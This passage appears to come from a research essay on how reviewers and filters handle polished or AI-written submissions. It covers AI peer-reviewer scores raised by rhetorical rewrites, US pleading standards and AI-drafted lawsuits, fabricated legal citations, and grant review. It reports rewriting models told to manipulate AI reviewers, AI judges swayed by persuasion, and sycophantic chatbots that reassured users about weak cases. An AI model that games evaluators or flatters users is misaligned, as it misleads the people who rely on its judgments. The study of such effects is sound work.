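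Style accounts for only part of this gain. One of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to try to manipulate the reviewer. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results did not support, which changes what a paper claims. The 0.45 points therefore measure what an author could gain from a careless automatic rewrite, and wording alone may add less.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that papers' scores from AI reviewers also rose without any change to the scientific content. Changing how the reviewer understood the paper worked much better than polishing its surface, and trying to explain away particular criticisms often backfired.

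Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, went further and separated polish into its parts. They began with 120 ICLR submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores, so that the set ran from very weak papers to very strong ones. Two AI systems, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote every paper along six dimensions:

- Evidence framing: how strongly the text emphasises favourable comparisons in the reported results.
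- Novelty stance: how confidently it presents its claims and their originality.
- Scope framing: how broadly it describes where the findings apply.
- Contribution salience: how prominently it displays its contributions.
- Technical register: how formal the technical descriptions are.
- Linguistic complexity: how elaborate the vocabulary and sentences are.

Each system produced a favourable and an unfavourable version for each dimension, always starting from the original paper. A paper might report that its method was right 84% of the time and the best existing method 81%. A version with favourable evidence framing could present this as a clear advance, while an unfavourable version could simply give the two numbers. Further rewrites combined all six dimensions, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals. Five AI reviewers scored them under standard and strict instructions,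 producing more than 42,000 usable reviews.

Comparing opposite versions of the same paper is a better test than only trying to raise its score. Any rewrite may change a score a little, and so may a second review of an unchanged paper. If the favourable version consistently scores higher than the unfavourable one, the direction of the rhetoric must matter. For each set of instructions, the table gives each version's average change in score from the original and the gap between the two versions, which is calculated from the study's averages. Scores run from 1 to 10.

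| Dimension | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap, standard instructions | Gap, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Contribution salience | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Technical register | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

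Difficult words and long sentences had almost no effect. The reviewers responded mainly to how a paper described its own evidence, novelty and scope, and the effect of this framing can decide a borderline case. The share of reviews scoring a paper at 6 or above, the acceptable side of the scale, was 13 percentage points higher when the evidence was framed favourably than when it was framed unfavourably. The difference was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope.

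For novelty and scope, most of the gap came from lower scores for the cautious version rather than higher scores for the confident one. A filter with this bias helps authors who exaggerate and penalises those who describe sound work modestly, so it may lower both the catch rate and the sound-pass rate.

The effects varied with the models involved. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its score after a rewrite, even a favourable one, while GPT-5.5 changed its scores less than most. Under the standard instructions, rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 that applied all six favourable changes together raised the average score by 0.29 points, but those by GPT-5.5 raised it by only 0.02. A second round with Opus increased the gain to 0.41, and a third added little. Showing the rewriting model a review of its first attempt worked no better than asking it to rewrite the paper again. An author can therefore gain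 something by rewriting, but the amount depends on how the rewriting and reviewing models match, which the author may not be able to predict.

Li and colleagues aimed to leave the science unchanged, and their software confirmed that items such as citations, code and figure files survived each rewrite. They relied on their instructions to the rewriting systems to preserve the meaning of the prose, so some versions may have altered a claim. The dimensions also overlap, since a paper that sounds more confident about its evidence will often sound more original. A favourable rewrite may sometimes make a real strength easier to see, which a reviewer could fairly reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records, that a score that changes while the content stays fixed shows that the reviewer is sensitive to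 presentation, but does not by itself distinguish manipulation from clearer writing or show any effect on a conference's decisions.

These rewriting experiments also tested only AI reviewers. Human reviewers may respond differently to the same changes, and they can learn to discount a signal once it becomes easy to produce, as employers on Freelancer.com did with tailored proposals. The papers were real submissions, most of them presumably with real experiments behind them, so raising their scores by half a point doesn't show that polish can get an empty paper accepted. *BadScientist* used empty papers but had no plain versions for comparison. To measure how polish changes a filter's catch rate and sound-pass rate, an experiment would need both sound and empty papers, each in a plain and a polished version.

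### Why a severe reviewer is not a resistant one

An institution that learns its reviewers are easily impressed may tell them to be tougher. Under the strict instructions in the study by Li and colleagues, the reviewer was told to start from a rating of 3, which means reject, and to go higher only for concrete evidence. It was also told not to reward polished writing or confident framing unless technical content supported them.

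The reviewers became stricter. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of the papers scored lower. But the order of the papers and the influence of rhetoric remained much the same. The effect of rewriting grew for some reviewers and shrank for others, so Li and colleagues conclude that strictness did not consistently change it. On average, though, the gap for evidence framing widened from 0.46 to 0.72, as the table shows.

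Severity is how low a reviewer's scores are in general. Resistance is how little a score changes when the presentation changes and the content does not. A simple model separates the two:

score = q + βr − s

Here q is the score the reviewer would give the content if it were worded neutrally, r is how favourable the rhetoric is, β is the reviewer's sensitivity to rhetoric, and s is the reviewer's severity. Tougher reviewers have a larger s, and reviewers who are less swayed by rhetoric have a β closer to zero.

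Suppose that one paper deserves 6.0 for its content but describes its evidence cautiously, and another deserves 5.6 but describes its evidence favourably. With the average effects from the table, the better paper scores 5.70 and the weaker one 5.89, so only the weaker paper passes at a mark of 5.8. If a strict reviewer takes 1.36 points off both, they score 4.34 and 4.53. Both then fail at 5.8, and if the pass mark also drops by 1.36 points, only the weaker paper passes again. Severity doesn't change their order, so at any pass mark the better paper can't pass without the weaker one passing too.

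Severity therefore acts like a higher pass mark. Resistance to polish can help an institution both catch more weak papers and pass more sound ones, because it corrects cases where a weak paper has scored above a better one. An institution can't tell from its rejection rate alone whether it has gained severity or resistance.

Strict instructions may even make rhetoric more effective. When Claude Opus 4.8 applied all six favourable changes, the average score rose by 0.46 points under the strict instructions, compared with 0.29 under the standard ones. The share of papers reaching 6 rose by 11 percentage points instead of 7. One possible explanation is that a reviewer told to look for concrete evidence gives more weight to the passages about evidence, which a favourable rewrite strengthens. Another is that lower scores leave more papers just below 6, where a small gain can lift them over the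 threshold. The study tested neither explanation.

Other attempts to warn AI judges have also had limited success. Hwang and colleagues told one of their judges to ignore any attempt at persuasion and mark only the solution. This weakened some techniques, but appeals to the effort behind a solution and to the judge's identity still worked. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning.

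Separate headings on the review form did not stop the writing from swaying scores either. In the study by Li and colleagues, both sets of instructions required reviewers to score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and list strengths and weaknesses, as well as give an overall rating. Changes in novelty stance and evidence framing moved the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score, although one might expect better writing to affect only presentation.

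A rubric does not necessarily help. A judge who scores a paper's "soundness" is still giving a general impression, only of a smaller subject. But checklists of narrow questions, such as whether the paper reports a particular comparison, can change what a judge catches.

Separate scores may preserve information that an overall rating loses. In *MLReplicate*, human and automated scores agreed fairly well on soundness (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) and contribution (0.84), but poorly on the overall rating (0.29). However, the comparison covers only ten papers, and the approximate 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide, at about 0.3 to 0.9 for soundness and −0.4 to 0.8 for the overall rating, so the difference could easily be chance.

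Asking reviewers the right question also achieves little if their answers don't affect the decision. Jiang and colleagues added a compulsory integrity check to the review form and tested it on 50 real and 50 invented papers. At least one of the three reviewers raised a concern on 86% of papers, up from 57% without the check. But the share accepted at the stricter pass mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. The published acceptance figures combine real and invented papers, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved.

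The check's results varied widely by model. The o3 model flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones, while the other two models flagged none of the invented papers. Under an all-must-pass rule, o3's check would have had a catch rate of 82% and a sound-pass rate of 55%, which would be far too harsh for most institutions. Still, o3's flags do distinguish real papers from invented ones to some extent, and the averaged overall score had no rule for using that information.

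AI reviewers may therefore be better at finding problems than at turning them into a verdict. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, which was limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and may have included more minor ones. But a model can make a valid criticism without giving it enough weight. In *BadScientist*, o3 could question whether a paper's results were real and still recommend accepting it, because nothing in the scoring rule connected the two answers.

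## Pleading standards and AI-drafted complaints in court records

A federal judge in the United States can end a lawsuit because the complaint, the document that starts it, contains too few facts, however well it reads. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist* had no similar rule for rejecting a submission that leaves out a required answer. Federal courts also keep records of millions of cases, most of them from before ChatGPT. The records include how each case ended and how long it took, but nobody can tell from them whether a lawsuit dismissed early deserved to succeed.

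### From notice to plausibility

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a plaintiff to give a "short and plain statement of the claim". A defendant who thinks the statement is inadequate can ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery, the stage when both sides must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can be very expensive, so filtering out inadequate complaints before it begins can save a lot of money.

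For fifty years after the Supreme Court decided *Conley v. Gibson* in 1957, a court could dismiss a complaint only if it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify relief, as Kilaru explains in *The New Rule 12(b)(6)*. Lawyers call this loose standard notice pleading, because the complaint mainly had to tell the defendant what the dispute was about.

The Court abandoned that test in 2007. In the case summarised in Justia's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused local telephone companies of agreeing not to compete with one another. They relied mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out of each other's territories, which might also have happened if each had separately decided that expansion wouldn't pay. The Court held that a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". Two years later, in *Ashcroft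 v. Iqbal*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) set out how a judge should apply this standard:

1. Set aside bare conclusions, such as a statement that merely repeats the legal definition of the offence.
2. Assume that the remaining facts are true, and ask whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable.

Plausible means less than probable but more than possible. Facts that are merely consistent with wrongdoing don't suffice.

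Only the removal of conclusions resembles a structural requirement. To decide whether the remaining facts are plausible, the judge considers the context and draws on experience and common sense, which is much closer to an overall judgment. Even the removal of conclusions isn't mechanical. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained after the September 2001 attacks, alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had knowingly agreed to his harsh treatment because of his religion and origins. Five justices set this aside as a conclusion, but the other four disagreed in a dissent by David Souter, who had written the *Twombly* opinion.

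Rule 9(b) raises the threshold by requiring anyone alleging fraud to state the circumstances "with particularity". Courts usually take this to mean who said what, when, where and how, although the plaintiff may describe the speaker's intent in general terms. The threshold is lower for people without lawyers. Under *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), judges must read their complaints charitably and discount poor presentation, and they often overlook technical defects. They may not, however, supply missing facts.

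### One dismissal, two complaints

Suppose that a warehouse has fired a night worker from Haiti. She asks a chatbot for a complaint without telling it much about what happened, and it produces this:

"Defendant engaged in a systematic pattern of invidious discrimination against Plaintiff on the basis of national origin, in flagrant violation of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Defendant's stated reason for terminating Plaintiff was a pretext for discriminatory animus."

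She could instead have written this herself:

"I worked nights at the warehouse for six years. On March 3 my supervisor Dale Pruitt told Rosa Lim he was done with Haitians on his shift. On March 10 he fired me for being four minutes late. Two people who aren't Haitian came in later than me that week and kept their jobs."

In the chatbot's version, the judge sets aside "invidious discrimination", "pretext" and "discriminatory animus" because they state the conclusion the worker wants the court to reach. The only facts left are that the company employed her and fired her. Companies fire people for many lawful reasons, so the complaint fails.

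The worker's own version mentions no law, but every sentence reports an event. The judge assumes that Pruitt made the remark and that the other two latecomers kept their jobs. From this the judge can reasonably infer that the worker's origin had something to do with the firing, so the complaint survives. If she had left out the remark and the comparison, the judge would have known only that a supervisor fired her for being four minutes late. That is consistent with discrimination but also with an unusually strict supervisor, and two judges might well rule differently.

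Both versions describe the same firing, so the filter measures what the document contains, which is only indirectly related to whether the worker has a good case. Judges often reduce this problem by letting a plaintiff amend the complaint, so the worker could add the facts she left out.

A dishonest plaintiff could ask the chatbot to invent Pruitt's remark, and that complaint would also survive, because the judge has to assume at this stage that its facts are true. The plausibility standard is therefore a presence-based criterion. So is Rule 9(b), since a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't investigate whether the detailed account of a fraud is accurate. The company's lawyers can check the facts later by questioning Lim under oath, and a separate rule allows courts to punish people who sign a filing without a reasonable basis for its facts. But to avoid the cost of discovery, a company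 may pay to settle a claim based on invented facts before anyone checks them.

### Better screening or only harder screening

The 2007 and 2009 decisions started a long debate about whether the new standard removes weak lawsuits in particular or just more lawsuits regardless of merit. An early review of the case law (Kuperman 2009) found that many courts seemed to be applying familiar principles in a new framework, although some judges wrote that the standard had become stricter.

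The main official study, published in 2011 by Joe Cecil and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, compared motions to dismiss in 23 district courts in 2006 and 2010. It excluded cases brought by prisoners and people without lawyers. The share of cases in which defendants filed such a motion rose from 4.0% to 6.2%, and the share of decided motions that judges granted at least in part rose from about 66% to 75%. The rise in granted motions came from dismissals that let the plaintiff amend the complaint. After adjusting for differences between courts and types of case, the researchers found a significant increase in the share of motions granted only in lawsuits over mortgages and similar loans.

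The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach objected in 2012 that success rates are a poor measure, because lawyers on both sides adapt to a new standard. Suppose defendants challenge 10 of every 100 lawsuits and win 6 of those challenges. If they later challenge 20 and win 12, their success rate is still 60%, but twice as many plaintiffs have lost their cases. Some people with weak complaints may also stop suing, which would make the remaining complaints stronger on average and hide the effect of a tougher standard. Using the Center's own data, Gelbach estimated that the decisions had harmed plaintiffs in at least 15% to 21% of the cases that faced a motion to dismiss, depending on the type of case.

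William Hubbard dealt with the same problem by studying lawsuits filed before *Twombly*, when plaintiffs couldn't have known that the standard would change. He found no significant change in dismissals. He has argued that lawyers were already writing detailed complaints for other reasons, such as impressing the opponent before settlement talks. His design isolates the effect of the 2007 decision on judges well, but it can't measure the effect of *Iqbal* two years later or how plaintiffs and defendants adapted afterwards.

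Neither of these designs measures merit, but two studies by Alexander Reinert came closer. In 2011 he examined complaints with few facts that had survived under the old standard but would probably fail under the new one, and found that they succeeded about as often as other cases. In 2015 he compared rulings from 2006 and 2010, and found that dismissals had risen, especially in civil rights and employment discrimination cases, with no sign that the surviving cases had become stronger. Success in such studies includes settlements, which can reflect the cost of a trial as well as the strength of a claim. Still, if complaints with few facts were mostly empty, they should have succeeded noticeably less often.

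Securities law sets a much stricter pleading standard. Since 1995, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act has required investors who sue for fraud to identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that create a "strong inference" of fraudulent intent. Marilyn Johnson, Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that lawsuits filed after the act were more closely related to outside signs of trouble, such as a company correcting its accounts. Stephen Choi, Nelson and Pritchard later estimated that the act would have discouraged many earlier lawsuits that settled for trivial sums, but also some that settled for substantial ones, particularly where no correction or official investigation had made the fraud obvious.

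This suggests that requiring specifics can select for merit when plaintiffs can get them. An investor can read a corrected set of accounts, and the warehouse worker knows what time she arrived. But if Pruitt had written about Haitians only in an email to his manager, the worker would need discovery to find it, and she can't get discovery until she states a plausible claim. The same requirement would then reject a sound complaint because the defendant holds the evidence. Economists' theory that silence is bad news doesn't apply to her, since she doesn't have the evidence to disclose.

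### Complaints after ChatGPT

Nearly all of this research concerns complaints that people wrote without AI, and much of it concerns complaints by lawyers. Chatbots have mainly changed who sues without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, people representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases. By the 2025 fiscal year their share had reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs. Most of it was in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and very little was in patents or securities fraud.

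Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, the detector that the *Organization Science* study used. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025, and reached 18% in the first months of 2026. With only 200 complaints in the 2026 group, the true figure could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

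Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language and often miss paraphrased machine text. One false alarm in 800 is reassuring, but people without lawyers are under-represented in the archive the sample came from, so it is weaker evidence about them. Their under-representation could also make the 18% an underestimate if they use AI more than lawyers do.

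*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines whether AI-drafted complaints fare differently, using 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, 12,451 of which were matched to court records. All came from two categories, civil rights and a group of cases under other federal statutes. A complaint was flagged as AI-drafted if it scored highly on a combination of three features: sentences of similar length, words common in machine writing, and a varied vocabulary. The measure is imperfect because some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, and it would miss complaints that a chatbot had only planned or edited. The main comparison covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, excluding those on court forms.

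| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last three rows include only cases that had ended. The dismissal rates come from 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases, so the true difference is between about 2 and 13 percentage points. The win rates are much less certain, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and plaintiffs won about three of them. The data are therefore consistent with either a modest advantage or a modest disadvantage for AI-flagged complaints.

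More citations did not protect these complaints from dismissal. This would be expected under the plausibility standard, because a judge needs facts about the dispute to decide whether a claim is plausible, and a list of precedents contains none. Cohen-Sasson suggests that language models are good at writing formal legal prose but less reliable at building a factual account from a person's own circumstances.

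### Why the two studies report different outcomes

Shah and Levy concluded that the quality of self-represented cases had barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days of filing, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, outright losses for the self-represented party fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

This does not necessarily contradict the worse results for AI-flagged complaints, because the studies make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT's release, whereas Cohen-Sasson compared flagged with unflagged complaints after it. In Cohen-Sasson's main comparison, flagged complaints made up 17.5% of the ended cases. If judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others, the overall rate would be 54.9%, only 1.3 points higher than the rate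 for unflagged cases alone. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss a difference that small, and the three-point rise that Shah and Levy found is large enough to include it.

Unfinished cases may also distort the comparison, as Cohen-Sasson acknowledges. Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with a court in which half the cases take six months and half take 18. Among lawsuits filed within the past year, only the quick ones will have finished, so an observer may wrongly conclude that cases have become shorter. Shah and Levy avoid this by following every case for 180 days. Cohen-Sasson's comparison doesn't, and AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are probably newer on average. More of the slow flagged cases would then still be pending, and early dismissals would be overrepresented among the finished ones. Some of the 7.5-point difference may therefore disappear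 once the remaining cases have ended.

A self-represented plaintiff who defeats a motion to dismiss and wins at trial will seldom do so within six months, so Shah and Levy's main results provide little evidence about the strongest cases.

### What a higher dismissal rate can mean

If the difference is real, it could mean that judges applying the plausibility standard recognize when legal-sounding prose is empty, but there are several other possible explanations. AI may have encouraged people to bring weaker cases because a complaint now takes so little effort to write. Chatbots that tend to agree with their users may have convinced some people that a poor case was a good one. Judges with more work may be reading faster, or reacting badly to a style they associate with fabricated law.

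Plaintiffs' inexperience can hardly explain the whole difference in dismissals. First-time plaintiffs might make more mistakes, but their share was only about nine points higher among AI-flagged complaints than among the rest. To account for the gap, judges would have to dismiss first-time plaintiffs' cases about 80 points more often than those of repeat plaintiffs. If judges were dismissing cases hurriedly, cases should end sooner, but Shah and Levy found that about the same share ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Courts may still have spent less time reading each document. The possibility that people used AI for weaker cases is the hardest to exclude, because neither study rated the merits of the complaints.

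It is hard to tell from the dismissal category how many complaints failed the plausibility test. Cohen-Sasson's figure combines cases that plaintiffs stopped pursuing, cases that belonged in another court, and a residual group of "other" dismissals. Most of the difference, 5.3 of the 7.5 points, is in the residual group. That group may include complaints that failed the plausibility test, but also ones that came too late or named someone who can't be sued.

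So the records can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a sound-pass rate for the pleading standard. They also contain no group of complaints that judges decided on general impression alone, so they can't show whether the standard did better than that kind of reading would have. But after ChatGPT's release, people without lawyers did not start winning a noticeably larger share of their cases, which is evidence against the simplest fear, that fluent legal prose would help empty lawsuits succeed.

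The additional cases cannot all have been worthless either. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some defendants may have settled only to avoid the expense of a lawsuit, but others presumably faced claims that people could not have brought before. As Cohen-Sasson points out, if many more plaintiffs sue and the success rate stays the same, more people obtain a remedy.

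### The cost of reading

Even a perfect filter would not have solved the courts' workload problem, because someone has to operate it. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry records an event such as a motion, a reply or an order. Most of the rise came from the larger number of cases, but each case also produced 38% more entries, up from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer produced 23% more, so self-represented people aren't solely responsible for the increase.

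Courts have to process a complaint even when it is hopeless. TechRound describes a lawsuit with no valid legal claim in which court clerks still had to read, record and publish every page. A court also has to rule on a bad complaint, whereas an employer can ignore a bad cover letter. Federal courts can't add permanent judgeships to handle the work, because only Congress can create them.

Better writing may save some of that time. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, even though these filings may add to the workload. A chatbot that has the worker's facts can put them in order, which can help a judge apply the plausibility test faster and more accurately.

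### Forms that ask for the facts

Court-issued complaint forms are a second structural device, and they shift some of the work from the judge to the plaintiff. The federal courts publish several for people without lawyers. On the general form, the plaintiff must state what each defendant did, with dates and places, and must not make legal arguments. The employment discrimination form also requires the date of the plaintiff's complaint to the federal agency that must usually deal with such disputes first. The night worker would probably have mentioned Pruitt and March 3 on that form, because its questions directly request the facts that the plausibility test requires.

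Forms can therefore help well-founded complaints get through, as well as expose empty ones. Similarly, the study of faked COVID-19 symptoms found that honest people gave many more checkable details once someone asked for them. Shah and Levy report that about 63% of cases in the simpler fields were in categories for which the courts publish a form, compared with none in the more complex fields. So the fields where self-represented lawsuits have grown fastest are also those where a form is most often available.

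There is little evidence on whether forms work as filters. The share of complaints flagged as AI-written rose by 4.3 percentage points among form complaints and 13.9 among free-form ones. The gap may exist because forms leave less room for a chatbot's prose, but their printed wording also makes machine text harder to detect. Flagged form complaints contained fewer legal citations than unflagged ones (4.44 versus 5.79 per 1,000 words), whereas flagged free-form complaints contained more than unflagged ones.

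Cohen-Sasson's win rates imply that people using forms won less often. Among unflagged complaints with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 8.4% of free-form cases, but 5.3% when the sample included forms. This doesn't show that the forms hurt their chances, because people who pick up a form at the courthouse may have different kinds of cases, or less help with them, than people who write a complaint from scratch. A court could test the forms' effect by giving them to a random half of self-represented plaintiffs and comparing both groups' results.

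A plaintiff can still invent the answers on a form, but a separate box for the date makes a false one easier for the defendant to find and dispute.

### State courts

State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, and most still use something close to notice pleading, so they don't require even the plausible facts that the federal standard does. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported on complaints from four state courts. Signs of AI drafting were almost absent in 2022 but appeared in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026.

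The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. The share of their complaints with signs of AI went from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), and about a third of lawyers' complaints in the county also had such signs. The overall figures exclude debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

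The researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate it, they collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found false citations, then estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than complaints from before ChatGPT. These filings are real legal examples, but they come from people who used AI carelessly, and complaints by careful users may look different. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

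None of this shows how many of the complaints were empty. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the same institute who did not take part in the study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Researchers have yet to study whether it helps people win in state court. It is also unclear how much AI has increased the number of lawsuits there. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but a researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 (*More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*) that administrators did not know whether AI was responsible.

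### Fabricated citations

The false citations in the Stanford researchers' examples came from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school. It collects cases in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a precedent that doesn't exist. In October 2025 it listed 486 cases, 324 of them American, according to Cronkite News (2025). OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the total had passed 1,200, with about 800 from the United States. The database includes only cases that courts noticed, so some of the growth may reflect closer checking.

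A legal citation is unusually easy to check because it names a case and a page, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up in a minute. The opposing side also has a strong reason to check it, and few other institutions have a second reader who gains from exposing a false statement. Lawyers often point out an opponent's invented cases, though judges sometimes have to find them themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

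Trained professionals with a great deal to lose still submit false citations. Of the 324 American cases in October 2025, 189 involved people representing themselves and 128 involved lawyers. Prosecutors have also submitted them. A California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four Nevada County criminal cases (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). Many of these people probably didn't know that the citations were false, so a penalty can deter such mistakes only by persuading people to check their work before filing.

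The penalties vary widely. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. A judge in Los Angeles fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 for citing nonexistent cases, one cent less than the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. People without lawyers have no law licence to lose, but TechRound counted at least 24 who had received a financial penalty since mid-2023, including one whom a judge in Illinois fined $1,500. If that count is nearly complete, at most about one in eight of the people without lawyers in the database had to pay.

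Checking citations catches only some of the errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* separates citations to nonexistent or misnamed cases from wrong page numbers, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the argument. A simple database search can find the first group. To find the rest, a person or program has to read the opinion.

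The check is also a poor test of whether a lawsuit is sound. The night worker needs no precedents in her complaint. If a chatbot added two invented ones, she could be fined, but Pruitt would still have made the remark. A lawyer with a baseless claim, meanwhile, can cite ten real decisions. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the state-court study, told Focal News that he worries about arguments that contain nothing invented but are still untrustworthy. A database search would pass such an argument because every case it cites exists.

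## Structured criteria and AI-written proposals in grant funding

A grant proposal is harder to check than a court citation, which anyone can look up, because most of the proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. Funders usually deal with this through structured review. They publish fixed criteria, ask several experts to score each proposal against them, and then combine the scores or discuss them in a panel.

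### Separate scores and one decision

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, simplified its criteria for most research project grants due from 25 January 2025. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* sorts five older criteria into three factors:

- Importance of the research: its significance and innovation, scored from 1 (best) to 9.
- Rigor and feasibility: the quality of the methods, including whether the sample is large enough and whether the team can finish on time, also scored from 1 to 9.
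- Expertise and resources: judged sufficient or not, with a written explanation of any gap.

NIH leaves the third factor unscored because it wants reviewers to consider whether this team can do this project, and to pay less attention to its members' fame. Each reviewer then gives a separate score for overall impact, which is not an average of the others, so an application can be weak on one factor and still do well. NIH structures how reviewers read an application but deliberately leaves the verdict to their overall judgment, to make room for unusual projects. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist* could similarly question a paper's integrity and still accept it.

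Other funders calculate a weighted total. Suppose the invented water fund scores vision, feasibility and cost from 1 to 6, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The empty application scores 6, 3 and 3, for a total of 4.5. The nurses' plan to test 40 wells scores 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 4.0, and loses. If the fund swaps the weights for vision and feasibility, the totals become 3.9 and 4.4, and the nurses win. A weighted total always lets a high score for vision partly offset a low score for feasibility. A minimum score of 4 for feasibility would reject the empty application under either set of weights.

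### How far reviewers agree

Fixed criteria do not make reviewers agree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they translated the number of weaknesses into a score. A funder could fix that difference with a scoring rule, but the rule would not help where reviewers disagree about what the weaknesses are.

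Such findings may overstate the disagreement. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies used only highly ranked applications, such as the top 18%, and that reliability was better when researchers analysed the full range. Ranking ten good proposals is harder than telling a good one from a hopeless one. But an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, still found low agreement on every part of NIH's rubric. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes agreement on the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships as very high, even between independent assessments.

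Adding reviewers helps, but slowly. If r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single review was 0.26, so three reviewers would reach only 0.51, and nine would be needed to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimate that funders would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application, depending on the study. Their own data cover 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, so retraining harsh or erratic reviewers would achieve little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured formats to bring small gains,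 but did not test either.

According to *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, choosing different reviewers would change the funding decision for roughly 17% to 35% of proposals. However, a filter against empty submissions only has to identify the worst proposals, and reviewers may agree about those much more often. Researchers have not measured this, and no published study has compared structured criteria with overall judgment on AI-written proposals, so the case for structured grant review as a filter rests on indirect evidence.

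### Writing towards published criteria

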